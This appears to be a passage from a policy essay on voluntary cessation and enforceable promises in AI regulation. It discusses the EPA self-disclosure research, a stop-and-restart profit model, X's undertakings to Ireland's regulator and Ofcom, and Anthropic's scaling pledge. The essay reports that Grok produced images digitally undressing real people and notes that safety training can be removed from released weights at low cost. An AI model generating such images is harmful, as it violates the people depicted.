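Economists have studied the related problem of how to persuade people to report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, found that rewarding people for reporting saves enforcement resources, because officials don't have to find those who come forward. Suppose a company that breaks a rule has a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine, or an average fine of $100,000. It would be slightly better off reporting itself and paying a guaranteed fine of $99,000. Officials would then deter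 violations almost as well as before, with less work.

The violator still pays in this example, so the argument supports lowering the penalty but not waiving it. The discount should also shrink as detection becomes more likely. If a regulator has already opened a case and the chance of the fine has risen to nine in ten, the company would settle for a reduced fine of $899,000. A developer that stops before anyone notices a problem therefore has a much stronger claim to leniency than one that stops under investigation.

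The EPA's Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, makes a similar distinction. The EPA divides civil penalties into an amount for the gravity of the violation and an amount for what the company gained by breaking the law. It waives the gravity amount for a company that meets nine conditions, and reduces it by 75% for a company that meets all of them except having found the violation through systematic checks. In both cases the agency can still collect what the company gained. It also agrees not to recommend criminal prosecution of companies that meet the relevant conditions.

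The company must disclose the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it, correct it, usually within 60 days, and take steps to prevent a repeat. The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm, breached an order, or closely repeated one at the same facility in the past three years. The company must also come forward before a regulator would probably have found the problem. X's restriction on Grok would have failed a similar test, because Ofcom had contacted X nine days earlier.

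About 28,000 facilities disclosed violations under the EPA's audit policy between 1995 and 2020, according to Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure*.

### Did the companies that came forward improve?

The best evidence for leniency comes from Toffel and Short's study of this policy at facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. They matched facilities that had disclosed a violation with facilities in the same industry that had not disclosed one. The matched facilities had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The sample contained 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. Toffel and Short then compared how the two groups changed over a period of up to five years after the disclosure.

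Accidental releases of toxic chemicals, for example from ruptured tanks, fell by 20% at the facilities that disclosed, compared with those that did not. That is about 0.35 fewer releases a year at facilities that had averaged 1.7. Inspections fell by 17%, although the EPA had never promised to reduce them. Its official position was that a company's own audits do not replace inspections. A former EPA lawyer told the researchers that the agency tended to regard a disclosure as a "red flag".

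The benefits depended on a facility's record. Among facilities with no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before, those that disclosed had 23% fewer releases and 23% fewer inspections than those that did not. Among facilities with worse records, those that disclosed showed no clear improvement afterward, and inspectors visited them no less often. In the published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) also reported that companies that disclosed complied better with regulations, and concluded that the lighter enforcement was justified.

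The study can't show that leniency *caused* the improvement. Companies chose whether to disclose, and a new manager might have decided both to report an old violation and to maintain the tanks better. Matching facilities on their past records does not rule this out. The facilities also reported their own accidental releases, so some of the decline could reflect less complete reporting. (The error could run the other way, since a company that begins to check its equipment may discover leaks it would once have missed.)

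Other research is mixed. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) found that audits had no significant long-run effect on compliance or inspections at manufacturing plants in Michigan. Innes and Sam (2008) studied the 33/50 programme, in which companies volunteered to reduce pollution, and found that the prospect of less scrutiny drew companies in and that pollution fell. But Toffel and Short listed Vidovic and Khanna's 2007 study of the same programme among those that found little measurable benefit from self-regulation.

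These facilities also differ greatly from an AI developer that stops a practice when challenged. Many of the disclosed violations concerned paperwork, such as failing to report emissions or label hazardous materials, and the companies had come forward before officials were likely to catch them. The EPA also continued to inspect the facilities after they disclosed. The study therefore gives regulators a reason to check less often on a company with a clean record that reports and corrects its own mistakes, but it provides no evidence about what happens when they stop checking altogether. Short herself concluded that watching companies works better than warning them, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*.

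Too much leniency can make matters worse. In *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, Innes and Guerrero compared US states that offered companies different degrees of protection for violations they found and reported themselves. Laws that protected the information in a company's own audits tended to reduce pollution, while sweeping immunity from penalties increased it. A promise to close every case once the company stops would be similarly sweeping. A developer could launch a risky feature, earn money from it until a regulator noticed, and then withdraw it without penalty.

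## The case for continuing until there is a binding order

A developer that can withdraw a feature without penalty may also be able to bring it back once the case is over. People who want oversight to continue until there is a binding order can accept that the company is sincere. A company that sincerely gave up a practice this year may still want it back next year, after its managers change or rivals release similar features, and an order would still bind it then. A court ruling on whether the practice was legal also clarifies the law for other companies and other victims, who learn much less if the company withdraws the feature before the ruling.

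### Why frequent defendants avoid rulings

Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) is the classic account of why some defendants care so much about rulings. Galanter, a legal scholar, contrasted "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, with repeat players, who face the same kind of proceeding many times and can plan across them. Someone injured in a car crash is a one-shotter who wants as much money as possible from this one case. The insurance company is a repeat player, so it also cares how the decision will affect the next thousand claims.

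The insurer can therefore settle cases that might set a bad precedent, even on generous terms, and fight those it expects to win. Galanter predicted that precedents would come to favour repeat players, because those players choose which disputes judges decide.

He cited figures on the US government's appeals to the Supreme Court. The Solicitor General, who represents the government there, approved appeals in only a tenth of the cases that the government had lost and could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of their losses. But the government won about 70% of its appeals, barely more than the two-thirds that appellants won overall. The figures show that the government was selective, but not that it gained much by being so.

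Galanter called his claims conjectures and thought that few lawsuits involve any disagreement about what the rules are. Retreating can also have drawbacks. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999) points out that a repeat player, not wanting to give in too easily, may refuse a settlement that a one-shotter would accept.

Large AI developers fit Galanter's description well. In 2026 X and xAI had to answer to Ofcom, a Dutch court and a US federal judge over Grok images that digitally undressed people, while a person shown in one of those images may go to court only once. The law on AI products is also unsettled, so the developers' cases are more likely than most to depend on what the rules are.

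### What a company could earn by stopping and starting

Suppose a practice earns a company $10 million a quarter, and a case against it takes four quarters to reach judgment. If the company fights to the end and loses, it earns $40 million before the court forbids the practice, and nothing from it afterwards.

Now suppose stopping for one quarter is enough to end the case. The company stops just before judgment, waits for the court to dismiss the case, and starts again. Someone sues immediately, and the company repeats the cycle. It earns 40 in every five quarters, so after five years it has earned 160, four times as much as it would have under an order.

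On the same figures, the company would let a judge decide only the cases it was more than 80% sure of winning. If it wins, it can earn 10 a quarter from then on. If its chance of winning is *w*, going to judgment therefore earns it an average of 10*w* a quarter, which is more than 8 only when *w* is above 80%. Because it would retreat from weaker cases, the resulting precedents would tend to favor it, as Galanter predicted.

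The voluntary cessation rule is meant to prevent this cycle, which the Supreme Court warned about in *Already v. Nike* and *Fikre*. The model therefore fits a regulator that closes its case whenever a company stops, or a court that applies the rule loosely.

A penalty can remove the gain only if it takes everything the company has earned from the practice since it last started. If the company pays a penalty *P* in each cycle, its average falls to (40 − *P*) ÷ 5, which reaches zero when *P* is 40. Laidlaw was fined only about 37% of what it had gained by polluting the North Tyger River. A fine in the same proportion would be about 15 here, and the company would still average 5 a quarter.

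Other changes to the model have different effects:

| Change | Average earned per quarter | Penalty per cycle that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 ÷ 5 = 8 | 40 |
| Each restart costs the company 10 in lost customers | 30 ÷ 5 = 6 | 30 |
| Later cases take two quarters instead of four | 20 ÷ 3 = 6.7 | 20 |
| The practice runs for two years between halts, because people are slower to sue | 80 ÷ 9 = 8.9 | 80 |
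| Nobody sues again | 10 | No penalty works without a case |

Damage to a company's reputation has the same effect as a fine, and losing enough customers would by itself end the cycle of halting and restarting. But that requires customers to notice the restart and object to it, and some may have wanted the feature back.

Faster cases help, and a second case may be faster because the court or regulator may already have most of the evidence from the first. But even if the second case took only one quarter, the company would average 5. The company's gain disappears only if a court can act as soon as the practice returns, which is easier when an order is already in place.

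If a company's voluntary halt ends a lawsuit and nobody sues again, the company does as well as if it had won. This can easily happen when the practice no longer affects the first plaintiff. Georgia Gwinnett College stopped a student, Chike Uzuegbunam, from talking about his faith on campus, and changed its speech policy after he sued. *Mooting Unilateral Mootness*, a student article in the Michigan Law Review, explains that he had left the college by the time an appeals court ruled against him. If the college had restored the old policy, he could not have challenged it again. The Supreme Court revived his case in 2021 only because he had also asked for nominal damages, a token sum for the past violation.

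The model also assumes that the company obeys the order. The Amsterdam court's penalty stops growing at €10 million, after 100 days. A company that earned more than that from the practice could profit by disobeying, unless the court then imposed a harsher sanction.

### Defendants who stopped to avoid a ruling

Most documented examples of strategic mooting involve governments. Davis and Reaves (2019) collected several in *The Point Isn't Moot*. Both were lawyers for the Becket Fund for Religious Liberty, which had filed a brief on mootness in the New York gun case, and they chose their examples to support an argument. The examples show that the tactic exists, but not how common it is.

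For nearly ten years, Florida's prison system won every kosher-food case brought by prisoners without lawyers. When a prisoner with competent lawyers sued, the state began serving kosher meals only in his unit and argued that the case was moot. An appeals court rejected that argument and ruled against the state. Massachusetts made a narrower concession, giving kosher meals only to the prisoner who had sued, and the court dismissed his case. Prisons still try to end cases by making exceptions for a single prisoner, according to *Bringing Cases Back to Life* (2025).

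The example closest to Galanter's theory comes from New York City. In 2019 the city council voted to repeal its ban on conversion therapy, which aims to change a person's sexual orientation. City officials still supported the ban, but they feared that a court would strike it down and endanger similar laws elsewhere.

The city had already done something similar with its gun rule, which let licence holders practise at only seven ranges, all within the city. It defended the rule through five years of litigation. Once the Supreme Court took the case, the city gave the gun owners what they had asked for in their complaint, permission to take guns to second homes and to ranges elsewhere. When the justices refused to drop the case immediately, the city filed a brief saying it had "no view at all" on the constitutional questions.

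In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. City of New York* (2020), a Supreme Court majority found the challenge moot, set aside the lower court's decision, and left the lower courts to consider whether the owners could still claim damages.

The city plainly wanted to avoid a ruling, but it could not have restored the old rule on its own, because state law now forbade it. The Court could also still take up the wider question in another case. Justice Kavanaugh agreed that the case was moot but urged his colleagues to address the treatment of gun rights soon, perhaps in one of several other pending cases.

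Davis and Reaves give one example of a defendant who resumed the challenged practice. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts challenged a federal grant that paid Catholic bishops to help victims of human trafficking, because the bishops would not spend the money on abortion or contraception. A new president took office, the government let the grants expire, and an appeals court held the case moot. Under the next president, the government gave the bishops the same type of grant again, and the ACLU went back to court. The dispute lasted nearly ten years.

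Nobody needed to plan this, because the voters changed the government. The same could happen at an AI company under a new chief executive. Davis and Reaves conclude that courts should ask whether a defendant can resume the practice, not whether it secretly intends to.

They also argue that private defendants have less reason than governments to end cases strategically, because companies usually face fewer similar cases and a halt does not protect them from claims for damages. The point about fewer cases is weak for a large AI developer. The point about damages is stronger, because damages reduce the gain as a penalty does, but only if victims sue and can prove their losses.

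Companies use a related tactic in class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many. *The Strategic Mootness Gap* (Lupo, 2026) describes how a company can pay the named plaintiff in full before a judge approves the class, then argue that there is nothing left to decide. It may send a cheque or deposit the money with the court. The tactic is especially common in consumer cases, where a legal cap on damages makes the full amount easy to calculate. Courts disagree about which payments end the plaintiff's own claim, but many let the class claims continue.

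A company could treat each new plaintiff in the same way, although it might eventually give up or run out of money. A developer might try something similar without paying anyone. If one woman sued it over fake nude images, it could block requests that used her name or photograph and leave the feature working for everyone else.

### Who pays for the next lawsuit

In the model, much depends on whether anyone sues again, which depends partly on who pays the lawyers. In the United States, each side normally pays its own, whoever wins. Congress made an exception for certain civil rights cases, letting courts order the losing side to pay the "prevailing party's" fees. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend a similar rule to plaintiffs whose lawsuit had led the defendant to change its conduct voluntarily, without a court order.

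The Supreme Court went further in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025). Virginia automatically suspended the driving licences of people who did not pay court fines. Several drivers sued, and in December 2018 a judge issued a preliminary injunction that let them drive while the case continued. Virginia's legislature repealed the law in 2020, before trial, and both sides agreed the case was moot. The drivers then asked the state to pay their lawyers.

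The justices held, by seven votes to two, that the drivers had not prevailed, because no court had finally decided their claim and granted lasting relief. Plaintiffs can still recover fees after a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce.

The drivers warned that officials who lost at the preliminary stage would now end cases strategically to avoid paying fees. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, called similar fears speculative. He thought the problem could arise in only a few situations because damages claims and the voluntary cessation rule both guard against it. He added that Congress could change the law on fees.

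Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied in dissent that it had just happened in Virginia, where the head of the motor vehicle department had lobbied the legislature for repeal, arguing partly that this would end the lawsuit and its "costly legal fees". She also pointed to the effects of the 2001 ruling. Federal agencies had refused valid requests for documents, then released them just before judgment to avoid paying fees, until Congress restored fees in those cases.

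Jackson has the stronger argument on incentives. Roberts's safeguards make it harder to end a case, but the lawyers still go unpaid when a case does end. Suppose each case in the model costs the plaintiff's lawyers 5. If the company had to pay this every time, its average would fall only from 8 to 7. If it never has to, the lawyers spend 20 over five years to obtain four quarters without the practice, and few would take the second case. *Civil Rights Attorney's Fees Awards Act of 1976* (2025), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, considered the decision a devastating blow to the financing of such lawsuits, because they often end after a preliminary injunction.

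The ruling can also prolong a dispute because, as Jackson pointed out, a plaintiff who already has everything she needs may continue to final judgment just to recover her costs. The effect on AI companies is less direct, because *Lackey* concerned a law that mainly covers claims against state and local officials. The ruling would matter more to them if courts read other fee laws the same way. Regulators do not depend on fee awards.

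### Does an order cost an honest company anything?

If a company has really given up a practice, an order forbidding it seems to make the company no worse off. In the model, such a company earns nothing from the practice with or without an order, while a company that plans to resume loses an average of 8 a quarter under one. A company that resists an order may be revealing that it wants to be able to resume the practice. A Dutch judge has relied on much the same argument.

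US federal courts do not accept a light burden on the defendant as a sufficient reason for an injunction. The government lost *W. T. Grant* even though an order would have burdened Hancock little, since he had sworn he did not want the board seats it would have barred him from holding. An order can also have several drawbacks.

An honest company may have to spend money on compliance, especially if the order requires it to achieve a particular result. Under an order like the Amsterdam one, a company could sincerely try to obey and still owe a daily penalty because users got around its filters. An order to keep a feature switched off is much cheaper to obey.

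An order may be worth issuing even if it imposes a moderate burden. Suppose that each quarter the practice does 10 units of harm and complying with an order imposes a burden of 1 unit. Without an order, a company that stops and restarts the practice would do an average of 8 units of harm a quarter. The order would then be worthwhile if the chance of the company doing this were greater than one in eight. So although the objection is right that an order imposes a burden, there is often still a case for issuing one.

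An order may also discourage legitimate work close to the forbidden practice. A developer facing a penalty for undressing people in pictures might refuse harmless requests for swimwear advertisements or medical illustrations. An order barring teenagers from Meta's AI characters could block the more suitable versions that the company said it was building. A narrower order would do less of this damage but make it easier for the company to bring back a close variant. The objection is strong against broad, permanent orders on products that change quickly, but weaker against rulings in general, because legal uncertainty also discourages cautious companies. *Mooting Unilateral Mootness* notes that a decision in a defendant's favour can reassure others.

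An order can also stigmatize a company, because customers and investors may treat it as proof of guilt even if the company accepted it to save time. This is unfair to a company that did nothing unlawful, but a court can reduce the problem by approving a consent decree without deciding who was right. If the company did break the law, it deserves some loss of reputation, and the public has an interest in knowing.

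The most serious objection is that companies will correct fewer problems voluntarily if they face an order anyway. In the model, a company that stops after one quarter earns 10, while one that continues until judgment earns 40. If both end up under the same order and neither pays a penalty, stopping early costs the company 30 and brings no benefit in return.

Penalties can solve this problem while still allowing the court to issue an order. Suppose a company that continues until judgment must pay back all 40, while one that stops after the first quarter pays back only half of its 10. The first keeps nothing and the second keeps 5, so stopping early is more profitable even though both receive an order. But this works only if someone can impose the penalty. In a lawsuit that can lead only to an order about future conduct, the objection succeeds, because the company does better by continuing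 until the judge rules.

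## The case for ending oversight only on enforceable terms

A developer can also end a case early by making a promise not to resume the practice that the court or regulator can enforce. The court or regulator then drops the case, and both sides avoid the cost of a trial. Nike made an irrevocable promise of this kind to a rival company, Already.

A company will agree to enforceable terms only if it expects to do worse by fighting. Stopping early means giving up revenue, so the company has little reason to settle unless it faces a penalty or a judge could stop the practice while the case continues. This position therefore still needs a credible threat, even if nobody has to carry it out.

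### What makes a promise enforceable

A judge can punish a breach of an undertaking without first deciding whether the original practice was illegal. The other party normally has to report the breach to the judge. The company does not have to admit anything, and the undertaking lasts as long as its wording provides.

Under EU competition law, a company under investigation can offer commitments to the European Commission, which can make them binding under Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003 without deciding whether the company broke the law. If the company breaks a commitment, the Commission can reopen the case. It can also fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and has to prove only the breach to do so. Microsoft promised in 2009 to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers, but left the choice screen out of a Windows 7 update for 14 months. The Commission fined it €561 million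 in 2013.

In the United States, a company that settles with the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, usually accepts a consent order without admitting wrongdoing. These orders typically last 20 years, and the company can be fined more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook accepted one over its privacy practices in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. If a company breaches a consent decree, which is a settlement approved by a court, a judge can punish it for contempt.

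A regulator may also accept commitments that it has no power to enforce directly, as Ofcom did with X in May 2026.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | How long it lasts | Admission of wrongdoing | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertaking to a court | The court, usually when the other party applies | As long as its wording provides | Not required | Punishment for contempt |
| Binding commitments in EU competition law | European Commission | A fixed or indefinite period | Not required | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover, daily penalties and a reopened case |
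| FTC consent order | The US government, through a federal court | Usually 20 years | Usually none | More than $50,000 per violation |
| US consent decree | The court that approved it | As long as the decree provides | Usually none | Punishment for contempt |
| X's commitments to Ofcom | Nobody directly | 12 months of reporting | None | No penalty unless Ofcom proves a breach of the Online Safety Act |

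How long a promise lasts matters because a company can wait for it to expire. The company in the earlier example earns $10 million a quarter from a practice and faces cases lasting four quarters. If it settled each case by promising to stop for a year, then started again, it would earn $40 million every eight quarters, an average of $5 million a quarter. That is less than the $8 million it could average if a one-quarter halt ended each case, but the practice would still be profitable.

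An enforceable promise protects the public if a company changes its mind, but a regulator can still cancel the order behind it, even a long one. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order that barred Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews, from selling a review-writing service. The FTC had finalised the order about a year earlier, but its new leadership considered it an undue burden on AI.

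### X and the Grok training data

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X's compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because X has its European headquarters in Ireland. In August 2024, the Commission asked the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit X's use of personal data to develop, train or refine any AI system. It was the first time the Commission had used its power to seek an order when people's data rights need urgent protection.

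The Commission argued that it had to go to court because X had refused to stop the processing or postpone the next version of Grok, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved*. X denied breaking the GDPR and called the proposed orders "draconian", arguing that they would prevent it from running essential parts of its platform in Europe.

At the hearing on 8 August, Ms Justice Leonie Reynolds agreed that the matter was urgent. She said X seemed to accept that extra safeguards were necessary, but had introduced them months after the processing began and had not given them to all users at once. She added, in remarks the Data Protection Commission (2024) later published, that X was already using data from that period to train Grok.

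The undertaking X gave that day was temporary. On 4 September X replaced it with a permanent one, and the Commission consented to ending the case. The undertaking covered personal data in the public posts of users in the EU and the wider European Economic Area (EEA) that X had processed to train Grok between 7 May and 1 August 2024. X had to delete the data and not process it again. Its lawyer told the court that X had already deleted it.

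The Commission had secured the deletion within four weeks, without a trial, but the undertaking was much narrower than the order it had requested. The dates refer to when X processed the posts, so even an old post could be covered if X had used it that summer. However, the reported terms did not stop X from training on posts it processed after 1 August, or require it to delete or retrain a model that had already learned from the data. The court also did not decide whether the training had been legal.

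The privacy group noyb was not satisfied with X's initial suspension. It filed complaints in nine EU countries and argued that the Commission again seemed unwilling to fully enforce the GDPR, according to heise online's *Suspected GDPR violations*.

On the day the case ended, the Commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, for an opinion on the use of personal data in AI models. In its December 2024 opinion, the board gave regulators general guidance, including on how unlawful training may affect a model's later use, but did not rule on X.

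In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into whether X's use of public posts to train Grok was lawful and transparent. The inquiry could lead to a fine of up to 4% of the company's global revenue (Reuters, *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data*, 2025). It appears to have produced no decision by early December 2026, some 20 months later. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a separate inquiry into the sexualised images people had made with Grok.

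Then, in November 2026, X suspended another kind of AI training at the Commission's request. X had been using information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). If the undertaking had been worded broadly enough to cover close variants of the practice, as Nike's promise was, the Commission might have been able to go straight back to the judge.

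The Data Protection Commission has since relied on less formal promises. It announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) that several companies had dropped plans to train AI on private messages, but it did not name the companies or mention an undertaking to a court. If one of them broke its promise, the Commission would probably have to start a new case, though it has already declared that such training violates the GDPR.

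There is a good argument for less formal promises at this stage, because these companies had only planned the training. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the regulator's supervision as a voluntary process that lets it influence products before launch. Companies might share fewer plans if each discussion could end in court. But once a company has agreed to give up a practice the regulator considers illegal, it loses little by making the promise binding.

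### X's promises to Ofcom

In December 2025 Ofcom began checking whether the largest social media companies dealt properly with reports of illegal hate and terror content. It gathered evidence from organisations including the Community Security Trust and Tell MAMA, which monitor antisemitism and anti-Muslim hatred. On 15 May 2026 Ofcom (2026) accepted three commitments from X:

- X will review suspected illegal hate and terror content within an average of 24 hours after someone reports it through X's dedicated UK tool, and at least 85% of it within 48 hours. It must meet both targets over each three-month period.
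- It will consult experts about its reporting systems, because some organisations could not tell whether X had received or acted on their reports.
- It will block UK access to accounts reported for illegal terrorist content if it determines that a terrorist organisation banned in the UK runs them, or that someone runs them on its behalf.

X must send Ofcom performance data every quarter for 12 months. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), X met the review targets in its first report, but Ofcom still had concerns about removals.

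X promised to review posts within a set time, not to remove them. It could review every post within an hour, wrongly decide that most were legal, and still meet its targets. Good Law Project, a campaign group that had complained to Ofcom, described the targets as limits on removal times, which would have been a much stronger promise.

The average can also hide long delays. If X reviewed 85% of reports in ten hours, the other 15% could average more than four days without missing either target. The targets also do not cover posts that people report in other ways.

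Ofcom does not have to rely only on X's figures. It planned its own large-scale analysis of how platforms handle such content, and it can legally require companies to provide information. In February 2026 it demanded detailed moderation data from X, Meta and TikTok, including how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the demands in the High Court and lost in October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026).

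Voluntary commitments are harder to enforce. Ofcom's *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance* (2024) lists the duties that the regulator can enforce, such as tackling illegal content and answering its information demands accurately, but does not include voluntary commitments. If X missed a voluntary target, Ofcom would have to investigate whether X had also broken the Online Safety Act. The missed target might be useful evidence, but missing it would not in itself break the law.

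Ofcom accepts such promises partly because it regulates more than 100,000 companies and formal investigations are slow. In August 2026 Ofcom acknowledged that the approach works only when companies are willing to engage and keep their word. It cited pornography sites that had failed to introduce age checks after it contacted them. Ofcom opened investigations into those that still did not respond or change. According to Good Law Project, X also gave way only when it faced fines and a formal investigation.

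### When a public promise becomes enforceable

A US company's promise may have legal force even if no regulator negotiated it. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and state authorities have almost identical powers. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House on safety testing and other matters. A few days later, the law-firm article *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the FTC could enforce at least some of them.

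The FTC would first have to identify a claim the company made, whether in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public speech. It would then ask whether the claim would mislead a reasonable consumer, judging by the overall impression rather than the fine print. Finally, the claim must be material, meaning likely to affect people's choices, such as whether to use the product. The agency has used this power against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary rules on transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

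Suppose a developer announces that it has switched off a feature for everyone but secretly leaves it on for paying users. The FTC would have a strong case if the announcement influenced people's decisions to use the product. Its case would be much weaker if the developer truthfully announced a "temporary pause" and later told users that the feature was back. Companies can be punished under consumer law for false statements about a halt, but the law does not generally require them to maintain it.

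Enforcement under the FTC Act has other limits. The 2023 article conceded that some White House commitments used vague words such as "developing" and "prioritizing", and that the companies had agreed only to what they wanted. A promise about testing models for dangerous capabilities may not be material if few customers consider it when choosing a chatbot. Private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, although many state laws allow consumers to sue. Companies settle most of the FTC's privacy cases, so courts have had relatively few chances to decide how far the theory extends.

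A first violation often leads only to an order, with penalties if the company breaks it. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million over misleading assurances to Safari users about tracking. The FTC could seek that penalty because Google was already under a consent order from an earlier privacy case.

This approach can also discourage companies from making clear promises, because a company can avoid breaking a promise by not making one. State laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks partly address this problem.

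### No findings and no precedent

If a deal ends a case before anyone has established the facts, the public may never learn what happened. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee about Grok's undressing of people in pictures. "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know", he said of what Grok had actually done (*Oral evidence*, 2026). If Ofcom had accepted a binding promise in January and closed the case, it might never have found out.

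A US judge, Jed Rakoff, raised a similar objection in 2011 when he refused to approve a $285 million settlement between Citigroup and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a US financial regulator, over mortgage investments. He refused partly because the bank had admitted nothing and he had no established facts to judge the deal by. An appeals court overturned his decision in 2014. It held that a judge should not require the agency to prove its allegations before approving a settlement, because consent decrees, unlike trials, are mainly about "pragmatism" rather than truth.

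The pragmatic argument is strong when an investigation would take years. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed fines of about €4.5 billion, but companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable. X's undertaking, by contrast, took effect at once. Cheshire similarly told the committee that Ofcom should judge itself by whether people are better protected, not by how much time it spends in court.

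A regulator can accept a promise about the future and still investigate the past. The Irish Commission did this in 2025, but it took seven months to open its inquiry after obtaining the undertaking. It would be safer to keep the investigation open when accepting the promise, and to set a date for a decision. The company would then gain less from the deal and might refuse to sign, so this works best when the regulator could quickly obtain an order anyway.

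A regulator can also require an admission as a term of settlement. Under Ofcom's settlement procedure, a company admits that it broke the law and gets a shorter process and a possible discount on its fine. The public learns more from an admission than it did from X's undertaking, but an admission may also help victims sue, so some companies will prefer to contest the case. Other developers also get less guidance from an admission than they would from a court ruling, because the company has not contested the law.

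### Terms that officials could not have won

Critics also worry that regulators can use the threat of a fine to obtain terms that no court would have ordered. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of winning in court but faces a £1 billion fine if it loses. Its expected loss is £200 million, so it might accept terms that cost it £150 million.

In *Commission v Alrosa* (2010), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that companies offering commitments to the European Commission may knowingly concede more than the Commission could impose on them. The Commission had suspected that De Beers, the diamond company, was harming competition by buying large quantities of rough diamonds from a Russian competitor, Alrosa. De Beers offered to stop buying from Alrosa altogether, and the court upheld the deal even though Alrosa objected to losing its customer.

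Alrosa's position shows that a company's consent does not always answer the criticism, since the terms may harm other people. A platform that hurries to review reports of hate speech might remove lawful posts by users who had no part in the negotiations. thinkbroadband's *Ofcom announces X commitment on illegal hate and terror content* noted that only Ofcom seemed to have published X's promises, which suggested a negotiated settlement. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to take illegal content down "swiftly" but does not set the 24-hour average that X accepted. Ofcom might have obtained a similar target by proving a breach and ordering X to correct it, but nobody tested that.

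However, the X cases do not suggest that regulators are usually in the stronger position. In Ireland, the Commission asked for an order covering any AI system but got a promise about one set of data. Large companies can also afford to fight. Cheshire told the committee that Ofcom's head of legal was one of two people facing 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X in the dispute over data demands. The criticism is stronger for a small developer that could not survive a long case, even if it won.

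Regulators can reduce the risk by limiting the terms to the suspected practice and its close variants, and by publishing a draft so outsiders can object. The FTC normally invites comments on its consent orders for 30 days. But consultation can make the terms harsher. De Beers and Alrosa first offered to reduce their trade with each other gradually. After hearing from other companies, the European Commission pressed them to end it completely. A judge who reviews the deal should therefore consider how it affects people who did not sign it, as well as whether the company agreed.

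## How easily a halt or a pledge can be reversed

An enforceable promise is most useful when the company could otherwise resume the practice quickly and quietly. In the earlier example of a company earning $10 million a quarter from a practice, stopping and restarting would stop being profitable only if each restart cost $40 million. A few kinds of halt might be that expensive to reverse, but many that AI companies announce cost almost nothing to reverse.

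### What resuming would take

The table runs from the halts that are easiest to reverse to those that are hardest.

| What the company did | AI example | What resuming would take |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted a policy text | Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI weapons | Publishing a new text |
| Added a filter or changed a setting | X's restriction on Grok's image editing in January 2026 | A little of an engineer's time |
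| Removed a feature | Microsoft's withdrawal, from 2022, of software that guessed people's emotions from their faces | Updating and testing the old code, then relaunching it to customers |
| Deleted data or model weights | X's deletion of European posts it had used to train Grok | Collecting the data or training the model again |
| Gave up a legal right | X's permanent undertaking to the Irish High Court | The court's permission, or a breach that risks punishment |

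A written policy is the weakest safeguard because it does not physically stop anything, so a company can break it without changing it. A formal approval requirement may make a policy slower to change than a filter, but the company also sets the approval procedure.

Deleting data or a model may not be final. The company may have kept copies, and deleting data does not remove what a model has already learned from it. A developer that deletes a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) usually still knows how it trained the model, so a second attempt may be quicker and cheaper than the first.

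Giving up a legal right doesn't physically prevent a company from acting either. X could break its undertaking as easily as it could change a filter, so the undertaking's strength depends on the penalty for breaking it and the chance that somebody notices.

### Why a developer cannot recall downloaded weights

Stopping can also come too late. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone, but once it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer again. The developer can take down the download page and delete its own copy, but the other copies still work, and their owners can pass them on. It could try to enforce its licence, but it would first have to find the people still using the model.

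A developer also cannot count on safeguards it built into the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assumed in its 2023 safety policy that someone could almost certainly remove a model's safety training for less than 1% of the cost of training the model.

Halting a hosted service works well but is easy to undo. Once a model has been openly released, neither a halt nor an order to withdraw it does much about the model already out. Oversight can achieve more before the release, or afterwards through penalties and compensation.

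### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented reversal of an AI safety pledge is Anthropic's. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how much they could contribute to a catastrophe, such as one that killed thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). More dangerous models needed stronger protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the level its models were reaching.

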